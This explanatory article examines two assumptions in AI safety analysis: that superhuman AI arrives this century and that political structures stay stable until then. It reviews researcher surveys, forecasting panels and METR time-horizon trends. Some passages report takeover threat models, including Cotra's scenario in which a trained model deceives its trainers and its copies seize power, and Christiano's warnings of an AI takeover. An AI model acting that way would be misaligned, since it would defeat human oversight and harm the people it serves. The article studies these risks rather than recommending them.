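# Two assumptions in AI safety analysis: superhuman AI this century and stable political structures

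## The two premises and where they appear

AI safety analysis is the study of how artificial intelligence could cause serious, large-scale harm and what developers and governments can do about it. The central technical problem is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. The rest of the work concerns governance through company policies, laws, and treaties between states. The outcomes that worry the field most involve systems more capable than any person. A common fear is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. Systems this capable do not exist yet, so analysts who want to judge how dangerous they would be, or how to prepare, have to make assumptions about when they will arrive and what the world will be like then.

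Two assumptions recur in AI safety analysis. The date premise is that someone will build superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks, this century. Many writers hold a stronger version, that superhuman AI is only years away. The stability premise is that political structures, the arrangements that decide who holds power, will stay roughly as they are while people are developing superhuman AI. These structures include states, laws, companies and the balance of power. The premise allows for ordinary changes of government.

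Writers usually state the date premise when they rely on it, but more often leave the stability premise implicit. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) begin by reporting that many researchers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains, within the next twenty to one hundred years. They question that range in their conclusion. The proposals they review include review boards for research, international mass surveillance and a legal ban on AGI. If AGI takes the full hundred years to arrive, each of these needs one or more states still able to enforce it then.

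### Milestones and dates

Arguments about dates easily go wrong because people attach the dates to different events. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance* describes how newer labels such as "frontier AI" and "foundation model", which writers often use interchangeably, have joined older ones such as "strong AI" and "transformative AI". Four milestones besides superhuman AI matter for the evidence on the date premise.

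The large surveys of AI researchers use high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as their milestone. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, define it as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They told respondents to think of "feasibility, not adoption", so the milestone can be reached without any worker losing a job. AI Impacts, which runs these surveys, says in its *FAQ* that it has kept the questions almost identical between rounds, which makes the answers comparable over time.

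AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) models AI progress as a sequence of steps. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is a system that can take over AI research entirely, meaning that a company would rather rely on such systems alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. A top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks, which puts it at the threshold of superhuman AI. The group reserves "superintelligence" for a later step, when the gap between the system and the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

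The remaining milestone, transformative AI, is AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. It is defined by its consequences, while the others are defined by ability, so one kind of milestone can be reached without the other. For example, if governments forbade the use of a system that met the definition of HLMI, HLMI would exist without transforming the world.

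The strength of the claim also depends on its cut-off year. "Superhuman AI by 2100" is a far weaker claim than "superhuman AI by 2030" because it allows seventy more years for arrival. A forecast of when a milestone will arrive (a "timeline") is therefore best given as a probability distribution over years. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of AI Futures Project gave one for an early milestone, the full automation of coding, with a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. On this forecast, the milestone is very likely by 2100 but less likely than not by 2030. Evidence of a slowdown could push the median back twenty years, making the 2030 claim much less plausible while barely affecting the 2100 claim.

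Some purposes require even less than the weak claim. Sotala and Yampolskiy compare AGI with asteroids. Under the more pessimistic models, a civilisation-threatening impact happens about once per hundred thousand years, which makes the chance in the next century roughly 0.1%, and people still consider preventing impacts worth studying. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought AGI this century was considerably more probable than that, and concluded that nobody should be highly confident either that it will arrive this century or that it will not. That is enough to justify a research programme, but not, for example, an emergency halt to AI development next year.

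The two premises also overlap, because the best-known evidence for the date premise assumes stability. Grace and colleagues asked researchers to predict when HLMI would arrive if human scientific activity "continues without major negative disruption", so the answers are forecasts for a world where no war or collapse stops the laboratories. A companion question, about when machines could do every occupation, lacked this instruction and drew much later dates (a 50% chance by 2116, against 2047 for HLMI). Grace and colleagues do not know why. They mention expected disruption to science as one of several possible causes, but the two questions also differed in wording and in what preceded them, so the gap is weak evidence that respondents expect upheaval.

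### Nearcasting and the Magma scenario

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, gave the clearest explicit statement of the stability premise. In August 2022 Karnofsky proposed a method called "nearcasting", which means answering strategic questions about transformative AI on the assumption that it arrives in a world otherwise similar to today's. A later piece on Karnofsky's blog, Cold Takes, explicitly calls this an assumption. The name "nearcasting" is modelled on "nowcasting", such as the website FiveThirtyEight's estimates of who would win an election held today, which is easier than predicting the result of the real one.

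Karnofsky's practical difficulty was that an action that helps under one theory of how AI will go may do harm under another, and it is hard to choose between theories when the event may be decades off. Analysts who assume a world like the present one can work out what would be best in it, then ask which expected changes would alter the answer. Karnofsky also expected some learning from repetition, because people who nearcast every few years can see how their conclusions change as the world does. The most substantive reason for the assumption is that it is most likely to be true if transformative AI comes very soon, since the world will not have had time to change much. Those are also the futures in which people have the least time to react and advance thinking is most valuable.

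The nearcast follows a fictional company, Magma, whose leaders have good reason to believe they can build transformative AI within about a year. Magma trains its models by trial and error on many kinds of task, and people reward the results they approve of. It can hold a system back for six to twenty-four months to make it safer without a less careful competitor deploying something similar first. Elsewhere, little has changed since 2022. AI has many new commercial uses, but it cannot yet fully automate science, the world economy is not growing by more than 30% a year, and no AI system can give its owner a decisive advantage over everyone else.

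The company comes from Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), in which Magma trains a model named Alex and copies of Alex eventually seize power from people. Cotra also assumes that earlier AI has not much changed the world Alex enters, and that research and economic growth are running at close to their present pace. Cotra does this "just to avoid distractions" from speculation about what an earlier speed-up would do. Cotra mainly expected slower progress, more specialised models and years of continuous deployment, with no sharp line between the laboratory and the outside world.

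Karnofsky concedes that people may be bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures, and that any nearcast will probably look silly in some respects afterwards. Karnofsky also concedes that a world much like today's, if it were one year away from transformative AI, would be about to change extremely fast. Karnofsky thought reality would probably be more gradual. If it is, less advanced AI will have had years to alter economies and governments before transformative AI arrives.

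A corollary of the argument from stakes is that the stability premise needs more defense on longer timelines. If, to use an invented figure, each year carried a 2% chance of a political break large enough to matter, the existing order would have about a 90% chance of lasting five years and about a 22% chance of lasting seventy-five. Someone who expects superhuman AI by 2031 can therefore assume stability with fairly little argument, but someone who claims only that it will come by 2100 has to defend that assumption separately.

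### Forecast, simplification or condition

Karnofsky and Cotra wrote down a premise they did not fully believe, which is fine. But the premise, "AI arrives in a world like ours", can be used in three different ways, and an objection that defeats it in one use may not matter in another.

*Foundational Beliefs*, an April 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, turns the stability premise into a forecast about specific leaders and companies. It starts from the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates, which give AGI a 25% chance of arriving before 2028 and a 50% chance of arriving before 2030. The post infers from these estimates that Donald Trump's administration will probably govern the United States while companies develop AGI, that Xi Jinping will govern China, and that the developer will be Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The post reasonably criticizes safety strategies designed for "some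 idealized government". Its inference about Trump is weaker, because the presidential term ends in January 2029 and Kokotajlo's estimates make AGI more likely to arrive after that than before it.

Events can refute a forecast of this kind, and the post lists some that might: a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, a war between the United States and China, and an attempt by the US government to destroy the country's leading AI company. Probabilistic forecasts are harder to refute. If 2027 ends without AGI, that does not refute a forecast that gave it a 25% chance, though a forecaster who repeatedly gives such odds for events that don't happen should lose credibility. Google DeepMind has also published the assumptions about timing and pace that its safety planning depends on.

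A simplification is an assumption that someone adopts to make a problem tractable, while doubting it or admitting it is false. Cotra's argument has three main ones: companies race to build the most powerful models they can, the training method keeps working at larger scales, and companies take only basic precautions against a takeover. Cotra adopts the first and third as a starting point for discussion and says outright that the reason is not belief in them. An objection therefore has to show that dropping a simplification would change the conclusion, and pointing out that real companies take more care doesn't do that by itself. Cotra anticipates this objection, claiming that a more realistic story would leave the main conclusion standing unless it altered one of the three assumptions. The assumption that the world stays politically and economically unchanged until Alex is not among the three,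 so Cotra's claim implies that upheaval before then would make no great difference to the argument about training. That may well be right about how a model comes to deceive its trainers, but it is much less obvious that upheaval would make no great difference to whether anyone could stop the model.

A premise can serve as a condition, the "if" in an "if ... then" statement. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) treat the date premise this way in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. They decline to argue that superintelligence this century is plausible and ask what good policy would look like if it were coming. A reader who thinks the idea mistaken may treat the paper as an intellectual exercise. Similarly, in a survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), machine learning researchers were told to assume that HLMI "will at some point exist" and then asked how good or bad the result would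 be for humanity. Proof that AI is a century away would not refute a conditional claim. A critic has to show that the "then" does not follow or that the "if" could not occur. Such proof would make the answer less useful in practice, though, and if the condition is remote enough, nobody need act on the answer.

Nearcasting serves two of these purposes. It is a reasonable condition for futures in which AI comes soon and a simplification for all others, where its value depends on relaxing it later, as Karnofsky promised to do. A plan worked out for Magma can mislead readers who treat it as advice for any future.

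### Until arrival, during the transition, and afterwards

The phrase "while superhuman AI is under development" is also ambiguous about how long the structures have to last. On the narrowest reading, they last until superhuman AI arrives. On a more demanding reading, they also last through the transition, the months or years in which the new systems spread and AI may be speeding up its own development. On the most demanding reading, they still exist after the transition.

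Nearcasting and the list of office-holders in *Foundational Beliefs* need only the until-arrival reading, in which political structures stay stable until superhuman AI arrives. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part III* challenges even that reading. It argues that the costs of bargaining, finding information, monitoring and enforcement shape institutions, and that near-term AI will change those costs enough to dislodge structures inherited from the early twentieth century. Its precedent is the printing press, which led to civil wars and eventually to the modern nation-state. Because the argument concerns near-term AI, it casts doubt on stability before superhuman systems exist as well as during the transition. The precedent is weaker evidence about speed, because the consequences of printing took generations to develop.

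Bostrom and colleagues doubt stability during the transition for a different reason. States typically need years or decades to develop and establish well-considered norms and institutions, and an intelligence explosion (a rapid acceleration of progress caused by AI doing AI research) would leave them less time than that. Existing agreements might weaken, legislators might rush through bad rules, and good rules might become outdated. They treat political stability as a goal for policy rather than an assumption.

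Disagreement is widest about what comes afterwards. Cotra, in an interview with Robert Wiblin, said there is a good chance that the world of 2050 will differ from today's as much as today's differs from that of hunter-gatherers. It is hard to imagine present constitutions surviving such a change intact. The forum post *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* argues that even an aligned superintelligence could defeat any opposition, so whoever directs it would not need to answer to voters. A reply to the post objects that dozens of serious actors in rival countries are racing at once, and that overwhelming military superiority did not give the United States political control in Vietnam, Afghanistan or Iraq. This is a fair objection to the prediction of a single winner, but a contest among many holders of superintelligence could also end liberal democracy. According to the gradual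 disempowerment argument, the present order could fall even without a victor, because people would lose influence bit by bit as AI took over the work that institutions now need them for.

Political structures can therefore stay stable until superhuman AI arrives and collapse afterwards. Suppose Magma finishes its system in 2029, when Congress is sitting, the courts are open, the Communist Party governs China and Magma files its accounts like any other company. The until-arrival version of the premise holds. Eighteen months later, the people who control the system have used it to put themselves beyond the reach of any court or army, so the afterwards version is false. Karnofsky's own view is somewhat similar, with a familiar world right up to the milestone and then a "deeply unfamiliar future".

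Proposals differ in which version of the stability assumption they need. A law that makes companies report dangerous test results can work if the state lasts until the systems arrive. Bostrom and colleagues recommend an insurance-like scheme to share the proceeds of superintelligence, which is more vulnerable to political change. They argue that most parties would gain from agreeing to it now, since nobody yet knows who will build superintelligence. But those who end up with the wealth would have to honour the agreement when they might have the power to ignore it.

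## Surveys of researchers and forecasters on when superhuman AI will arrive

Those who defend the assumption that superhuman AI will arrive this century usually begin with expert forecasts. The longest series of these is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, each time inviting researchers who had published at leading AI venues.

### The AI Impacts series

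In 2016, the combined answers of 352 researchers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061. In 2022, the combined answers of 738 researchers moved that date to 2060. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) first reported it as 2059, before small corrections to the code and data. The third survey, sent out in autumn 2023 after the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4, had 2,778 respondents and gave 2047, thirteen years earlier than the 2022 survey. The date for a 10% chance moved from 2029 to 2027. AI Impacts had also widened its pool from two publication venues to six, but Grace and colleagues found that this made no notable difference to opinion.

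Forecasts for narrower abilities changed much less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys had 32 tasks in common, and the average 50% date for these moved one year earlier, though for 11 of them the date moved later. Many of the tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates had little room to move, which explains part of the difference. Still, if researchers based their HLMI date on their views about particular abilities, it is odd that this date moved thirteen years while the task dates hardly changed. Many respondents were probably giving a general impression of how fast the field was advancing, and progress in 2023 was impressive.

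AI Impacts polled another 1,580 researchers in December 2024 and released the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". At least one forecast did not move earlier, however. Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. The 2023 aggregate forecast for the same kind of problem was 2050.

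About 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers contacted in 2023 took part, and critics often suspect that people worried about AI are more likely to answer such surveys. However, the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", AI Impacts paid people to respond, and just 10.3% of respondents said that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. AI Impacts found only one sizeable skew in the dates. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to reply, and those who did expected HLMI eleven years earlier than everyone else, so a perfect response rate would probably have made the forecast date slightly earlier.

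### How thousands of answers become one date

AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents to one of two forms of its questions about dates. In the fixed-probabilities form, respondents give the number of years until they would put the chance of HLMI at 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years form, they give the chance that HLMI will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both forms produce three points per person, each pairing a year with a probability. The analysts fit a smooth rising curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's points, then take the mean of everyone's probabilities for each calendar year. The headline date of 2047 is the year in which that mean reaches 50%, and possibly no respondent named that year.

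In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis published by AI Impacts, Adamczewski (2024) tested how much each of these steps matters. Replacing the gamma curves with flexible curves that match every respondent's points exactly barely changed the overall result, even though gamma curves can distort individual forecasts. A gamma curve has two adjustable parameters and cannot match every set of three points, so a respondent who thought an event 90% likely within 150 years could end up with a curve that put it at 99.98%.

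The choice of average makes a much bigger difference. Suppose five researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2050 at 2%, 5%, 10%, 90% and 95%. The mean is about 40%, which is far from every answer, and the median is 10%, which doesn't reflect how confident the last two researchers are. The real answers about automating every occupation have roughly this shape for 2040 and 2060, with most people near zero and a minority far above. For 2080, the answers cluster near 0% and 100%. Averaging the years instead of the probabilities isn't useful, because a few people entered enormous numbers. The mean answer for a 50% chance of automating every occupation is about 784,000 years.

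Adamczewski's preferred summary uses the median respondent and pools the questions about tasks with those about occupations. It gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The same survey therefore yields a midpoint of 2047 or 2073, depending only on the analysis. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement and very low confidence that using the median is.

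### Tasks, occupations and the form of the question

The wording of the questions affects the results at least as much as the analysis does. The surveys include a question about HLMI, which concerns every task, and a companion question about "full automation of labor", which concerns every occupation. The table gives the median raw answers from 2023, as Adamczewski reports them.

| Question | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation |
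|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | – |
| Chance within 50 years | – | 10% |

Researchers' forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) depended on how the question was asked. Those asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving typically chose one 20 years away. Those asked for the probability of HLMI within a set number of years typically gave 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years. After curve-fitting and averaging, the first form gives 17 years (roughly 2040) and the second gives 34 years (roughly 2057). Researchers were assigned a form at random, so the two groups' real opinions should not differ much. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate,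 so they weight the two equally to produce the headline forecast of 2047.

The gap between the columns is harder to explain. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, since occupations consist of tasks, yet all three surveys from 2016 to 2023 put full automation more than sixty years after HLMI. Besides the missing instruction about disruption to science, Grace and colleagues suggest that people may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or may instead predict when employers will actually adopt the machines. The earlier questions may matter too. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they expect to be among the last automated. HLMI also has to wait for the hardest case, but the HLMI question doesn't prompt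 respondents to think of one. The influence of the earlier questions seems the most plausible explanation, though AI Impacts would have to vary them separately to confirm it.

Whether the survey supports the weak form of the date premise depends on which column is used. The averaged HLMI curve reaches 80% in 2110, so researchers think this milestone fairly likely by the end of the century. The occupations curve reaches 50% only in 2116, which makes full automation this century slightly less likely than not. Adamczewski found that other writers quote the HLMI figures far more often. Anyone who cites the survey as support for superhuman AI this century should mention that the same researchers gave a less than even chance when the question was worded differently.

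The surveys are good evidence that informed opinion varies widely. On the pooled questions, a quarter of researchers put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1% and another quarter put it above 60%. Experts therefore do not agree on whether superhuman AI is near or far away. Many of them do not seem to realise how divided they are, since 44% told AI Impacts that they did "not much" disagree with the typical AI researcher about HLMI. The surveys are weak evidence of when superhuman AI will arrive. Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents are experts in AI research who may have no particular skill at forecasting, and AI Impacts tells readers to treat the figures as rough estimates.

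### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) tries to address the objection about forecasting skill by regularly polling superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, as well as AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

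The panel's milestone is a commercially available AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, judged by 2025 performance, and cost no more to run than five times the equivalent human labour. The institute calls this AGI. A footnote to the same post instead defines the milestone as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard of performance and closer to superhuman AI.

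The institute asked for the probability that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and for the year in which this would happen if it ever did. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a probability of 80%. The experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

Those years are conditional on the milestone arriving this century, though the institute's heading omits the condition. Multiplying the experts' answers gives a rough unconditional forecast of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with even odds somewhere in the late 2050s. The forecast is rough because medians of separate answers do not multiply exactly. The panel is more cautious than the HLMI respondents, even though its milestone is easier in several ways. It leaves out physical work, allows the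 machine to cost more than the person, and does not require AI to beat the very best people. However, the system also has to be on sale, and a majority of the panel has to recognise it, which could take a while because experts who now disagree about what counts as intelligence may still disagree once the system exists.

The panel's estimates of AI's importance have also risen. In summer 2025 and again in this wave, the institute asked how AI would rank by 2040 on a ten-point scale of technological importance, where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These are modest changes for nine months, though the superforecasters' was about twice as large as the experts'. Experts now give an 11% chance that AI will rank as a 10.

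### The dispute over the scenario question

An earlier wave of the same panel shows that a survey result can change meaning between the questionnaire and the summary. The institute described three scenarios for AI in 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

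*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the questionnaire had instead asked panelists to estimate what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the state of AI. An expert who answered 23% for "rapid" might be certain that 23% of panelists would choose it, and so see no chance of it being the majority verdict. Another expert might give the same answer because they saw a 23% chance of progress so fast that every panelist would choose "rapid", and otherwise expected nobody to. Only the second expert believes what the institute reported. The critic concluded that there was no way to recover probabilities from the answers.

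The institute accepted the point and changed its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario as the best fit. The critic also cited a 2023 survey on existential risk by the institute, in which the wording of a question changed people's estimates.

A separate complaint is that even the survey's slow scenario may be too fast. It has household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes by 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* compares this with Metaculus, a forecasting site whose users lean towards fast AI progress, where the median date for a reliable general household robot was mid-2032. The Metaculus question has stricter conditions, so the comparison is loose. But panelists who expected less progress than the slow scenario had no option to choose, which can make slow progress look like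 the pessimistic extreme.

None of this undermines the wave 8 figures for AGI, because the institute did ask for a probability there, though the event being forecast is still a panel vote.

### How well the forecasters have done

Unlike forecasts for 2050, forecasts for 2025 and 2026 can now be checked. In October 2026, Todd, who sits on the LEAP panel, compared many of them with what had happened and found that nearly everyone had underestimated the pace of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts less so.

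Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult problems with known answers, run by the research group Epoch AI. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on it by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. AI scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. That month OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and in October it announced AI solutions to hundreds of other open problems. The researchers surveyed in December 2024 had expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem about 28 years later. Todd, who wrote much later and had short timelines, had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few to foresee it, in a July 2025 forecast that the AI critic Gary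 Marcus called "pure fantasy".

Progress in programming and revenue also outpaced forecasts. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd's above-average forecast was 23% by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year before that. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Most of the panel expected METR's time horizon (the length of software task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time) to reach about three hours by the end of 2026. It did so in the spring, while the wave 8 poll was still open.

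A few forecasts were too fast. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic by Todd's estimate, since what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen. Progress has run at 70% to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, AI Futures Project's scenario of very rapid development. But *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, projecting $38 billion a year for the leading company in September 2026, compared with about $65 billion for Anthropic. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of the year may prove too high, while his prediction of a six-hour time horizon by then looks about right. Most forecasters were also correct that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, which shows that rapid gains in ability need not quickly affect the economy.

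Todd gives two reasons for the misses. First, it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd, like many others, forecast a rate between the old trend and the new one. Second, steady progress multiplies benchmark scores while they are low, but many people expected it to add a fixed number of points. After a rise from 2% to 4%, they expected a later rise from 10% to about 12%, when they should have expected one from 10% to 20%.

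Some of the forecasts Todd assesses are Todd's own, only a handful are formal, and the questions lean towards things AI companies optimise for. The verdict from a second check is milder. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, people who took part in a similar exercise for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. They expected fast progress, with a median date of 2030 for human-level machine intelligence, which may be why they did better than the LEAP panel.

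Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared participants in the 2025 exercise who expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later, and found that the two groups scored about equally well. The results therefore do not settle the argument in favor of the earliest dates. People can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still infer timelines from them that differ by decades, as Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil do. Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued for multi-decade timelines.

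The mathematics results are harder to dismiss. Researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem three years after HLMI, making it one of the last things they thought AI would do. They also expected AI to install the wiring in a new house well before it proved publishable theorems, but the theorems came first. AI may be much further along than they believed, or they may have had the order wrong and mathematics was never going to be among the last abilities to arrive. Both explanations are probably partly right. Either way, forecasters who chose a late date because they thought mathematics was hard for AI have lost their reason for it. The case for a late date is weakened much less if it rests on the difficulty of physical work or the messiness of real jobs.

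### Changes of mind in autumn 2026

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel took the first reading. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, and gives the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason. The second milestone is close to superhuman AI as defined here, and Patel's date for it is about twenty years earlier than the LEAP panel's median for an easier milestone.

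Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, has grown more alarmed about the danger but has not named a date for superhuman AI. In September, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, according to Forbes Australia, Christiano spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He must therefore think it at least as likely that AI capable of a takeover will exist by the end of 2029. Such AI might not meet the definition of HLMI, because a system could be dangerous long before it could do every job.

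Patel and Christiano follow the field closely, and their reasons deserve attention. But two public changes of forecast are weak evidence of what experts in general think, because people who keep the same forecast for a year seldom make the news. Asking the LEAP panel its question again would be more informative. The panel last gave its dates for AGI in May, four months before the Navier–Stokes result.

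## Trend extrapolation, forecasting models and measurement inside an AI company

Forecasters can measure how quickly AI is improving and project the trend forward, instead of asking people when superhuman AI will arrive. The best-known measure is the time horizon, which comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models.

### The time horizon and its limits

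METR gives AI models tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have also done, and rates each task's difficulty by how long the people took. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, so this horizon is longer than the same model's 80% horizon, the measure used in the LEAP panel's forecasts. Both horizons are measured in human working time, so a model with a five-hour horizon may spend ten minutes on a job that would take a person five hours.

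METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or slightly more than tripled each year. In January 2026 it released a revised test, Time Horizon 1.1, which added more long tasks, removed some flawed ones, and showed a much steeper trend. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the revision, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) has driven much of the recent improvement, and companies cannot keep raising its share of their computing budgets once that share is large. The acceleration also appears outside METR's tasks. Epoch AI found strong evidence of it on three of four capability measures and attributed it to "reasoning models", which work through a problem step by step before answering.

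By then the test was running out of hard tasks. In January the longest measured 50% horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months Opus 4.6 had scored about twelve hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the prediction much too conservative. But the 95% confidence interval for the twelve-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. As the newsletter Understanding AI explains, METR can put an upper limit on a model's ability only if the model fails some tasks, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. METR also had few very long tasks, and it had guessed how long many of those take people because nobody had been timed doing them.

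The full title of METR's November 2026 capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress remained exponential where a computer can check the answer but was weaker where success depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Longer tasks make it possible to keep measuring progress on checkable work, at some expense. Measuring judgment is harder because someone has to decide what counts as good judgment before anyone can score it.

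Equal increases in task length also don't represent equal increases in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people thirty minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily each time the human time doubles. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This is a good reason to distrust a trend line fitted through the early years. It doesn't explain away the recent growth, because the leading models had left the easier range well before they reached five hours, and every doubling since they left it has required a larger increase in difficulty.

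A more serious doubt is whether horizons on tidy tasks carry over to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared METR-style projections with data that OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI. Naam estimated the leading 80% horizon on 1 September at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central figure for real tasks and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply real-work horizons of about twelve minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Naam converted the 26.7 hours from another index, and it is far above the six hours that Benjamin Todd expected by the end of 2026, but even six hours would be thirty times OpenAI's figure. Some of the tasks that employees give AI may be impossible, which would lower the success rate at every length. Naam answers this objection, and impossible tasks alone are unlikely to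 explain a gap this wide.

### A worked extrapolation

To get a date from a horizon, a forecaster needs a starting point, a doubling time, and the horizon at which AI would reach some milestone. AI Futures Project uses the automated coder (AC) milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Suppose AC requires an 80% horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. The 80% horizon reached about three hours in spring 2026. Growing from 3 hours to 2,000 is a 667-fold increase, or about 9.4 doublings (log₂ 667). At four months per doubling, that would take about 37.5 months from the start of May 2026, so AC would arrive in June 2029.

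The table repeats the calculation for other values.

| Doubling time | AC requires one working year | AC requires three working years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | June 2029 | December 2029 |
| 5.5 months | August 2030 | May 2031 |
| 7 months | October 2031 | September 2032 |

Tripling the required horizon adds only 1.6 doublings, or between six and eleven months. Lengthening the doubling time from four months to seven adds more than two years. The starting point matters least. If the horizon in spring was really six hours, each date moves forward by one doubling time.

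The table makes the forecast look more constrained than it is. AI Futures Project concedes that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite horizon does. The doubling time may also change. It would shorten if AI sped up AI research and lengthen if companies ran short of computing power.

### The AI Futures Model and its revisions

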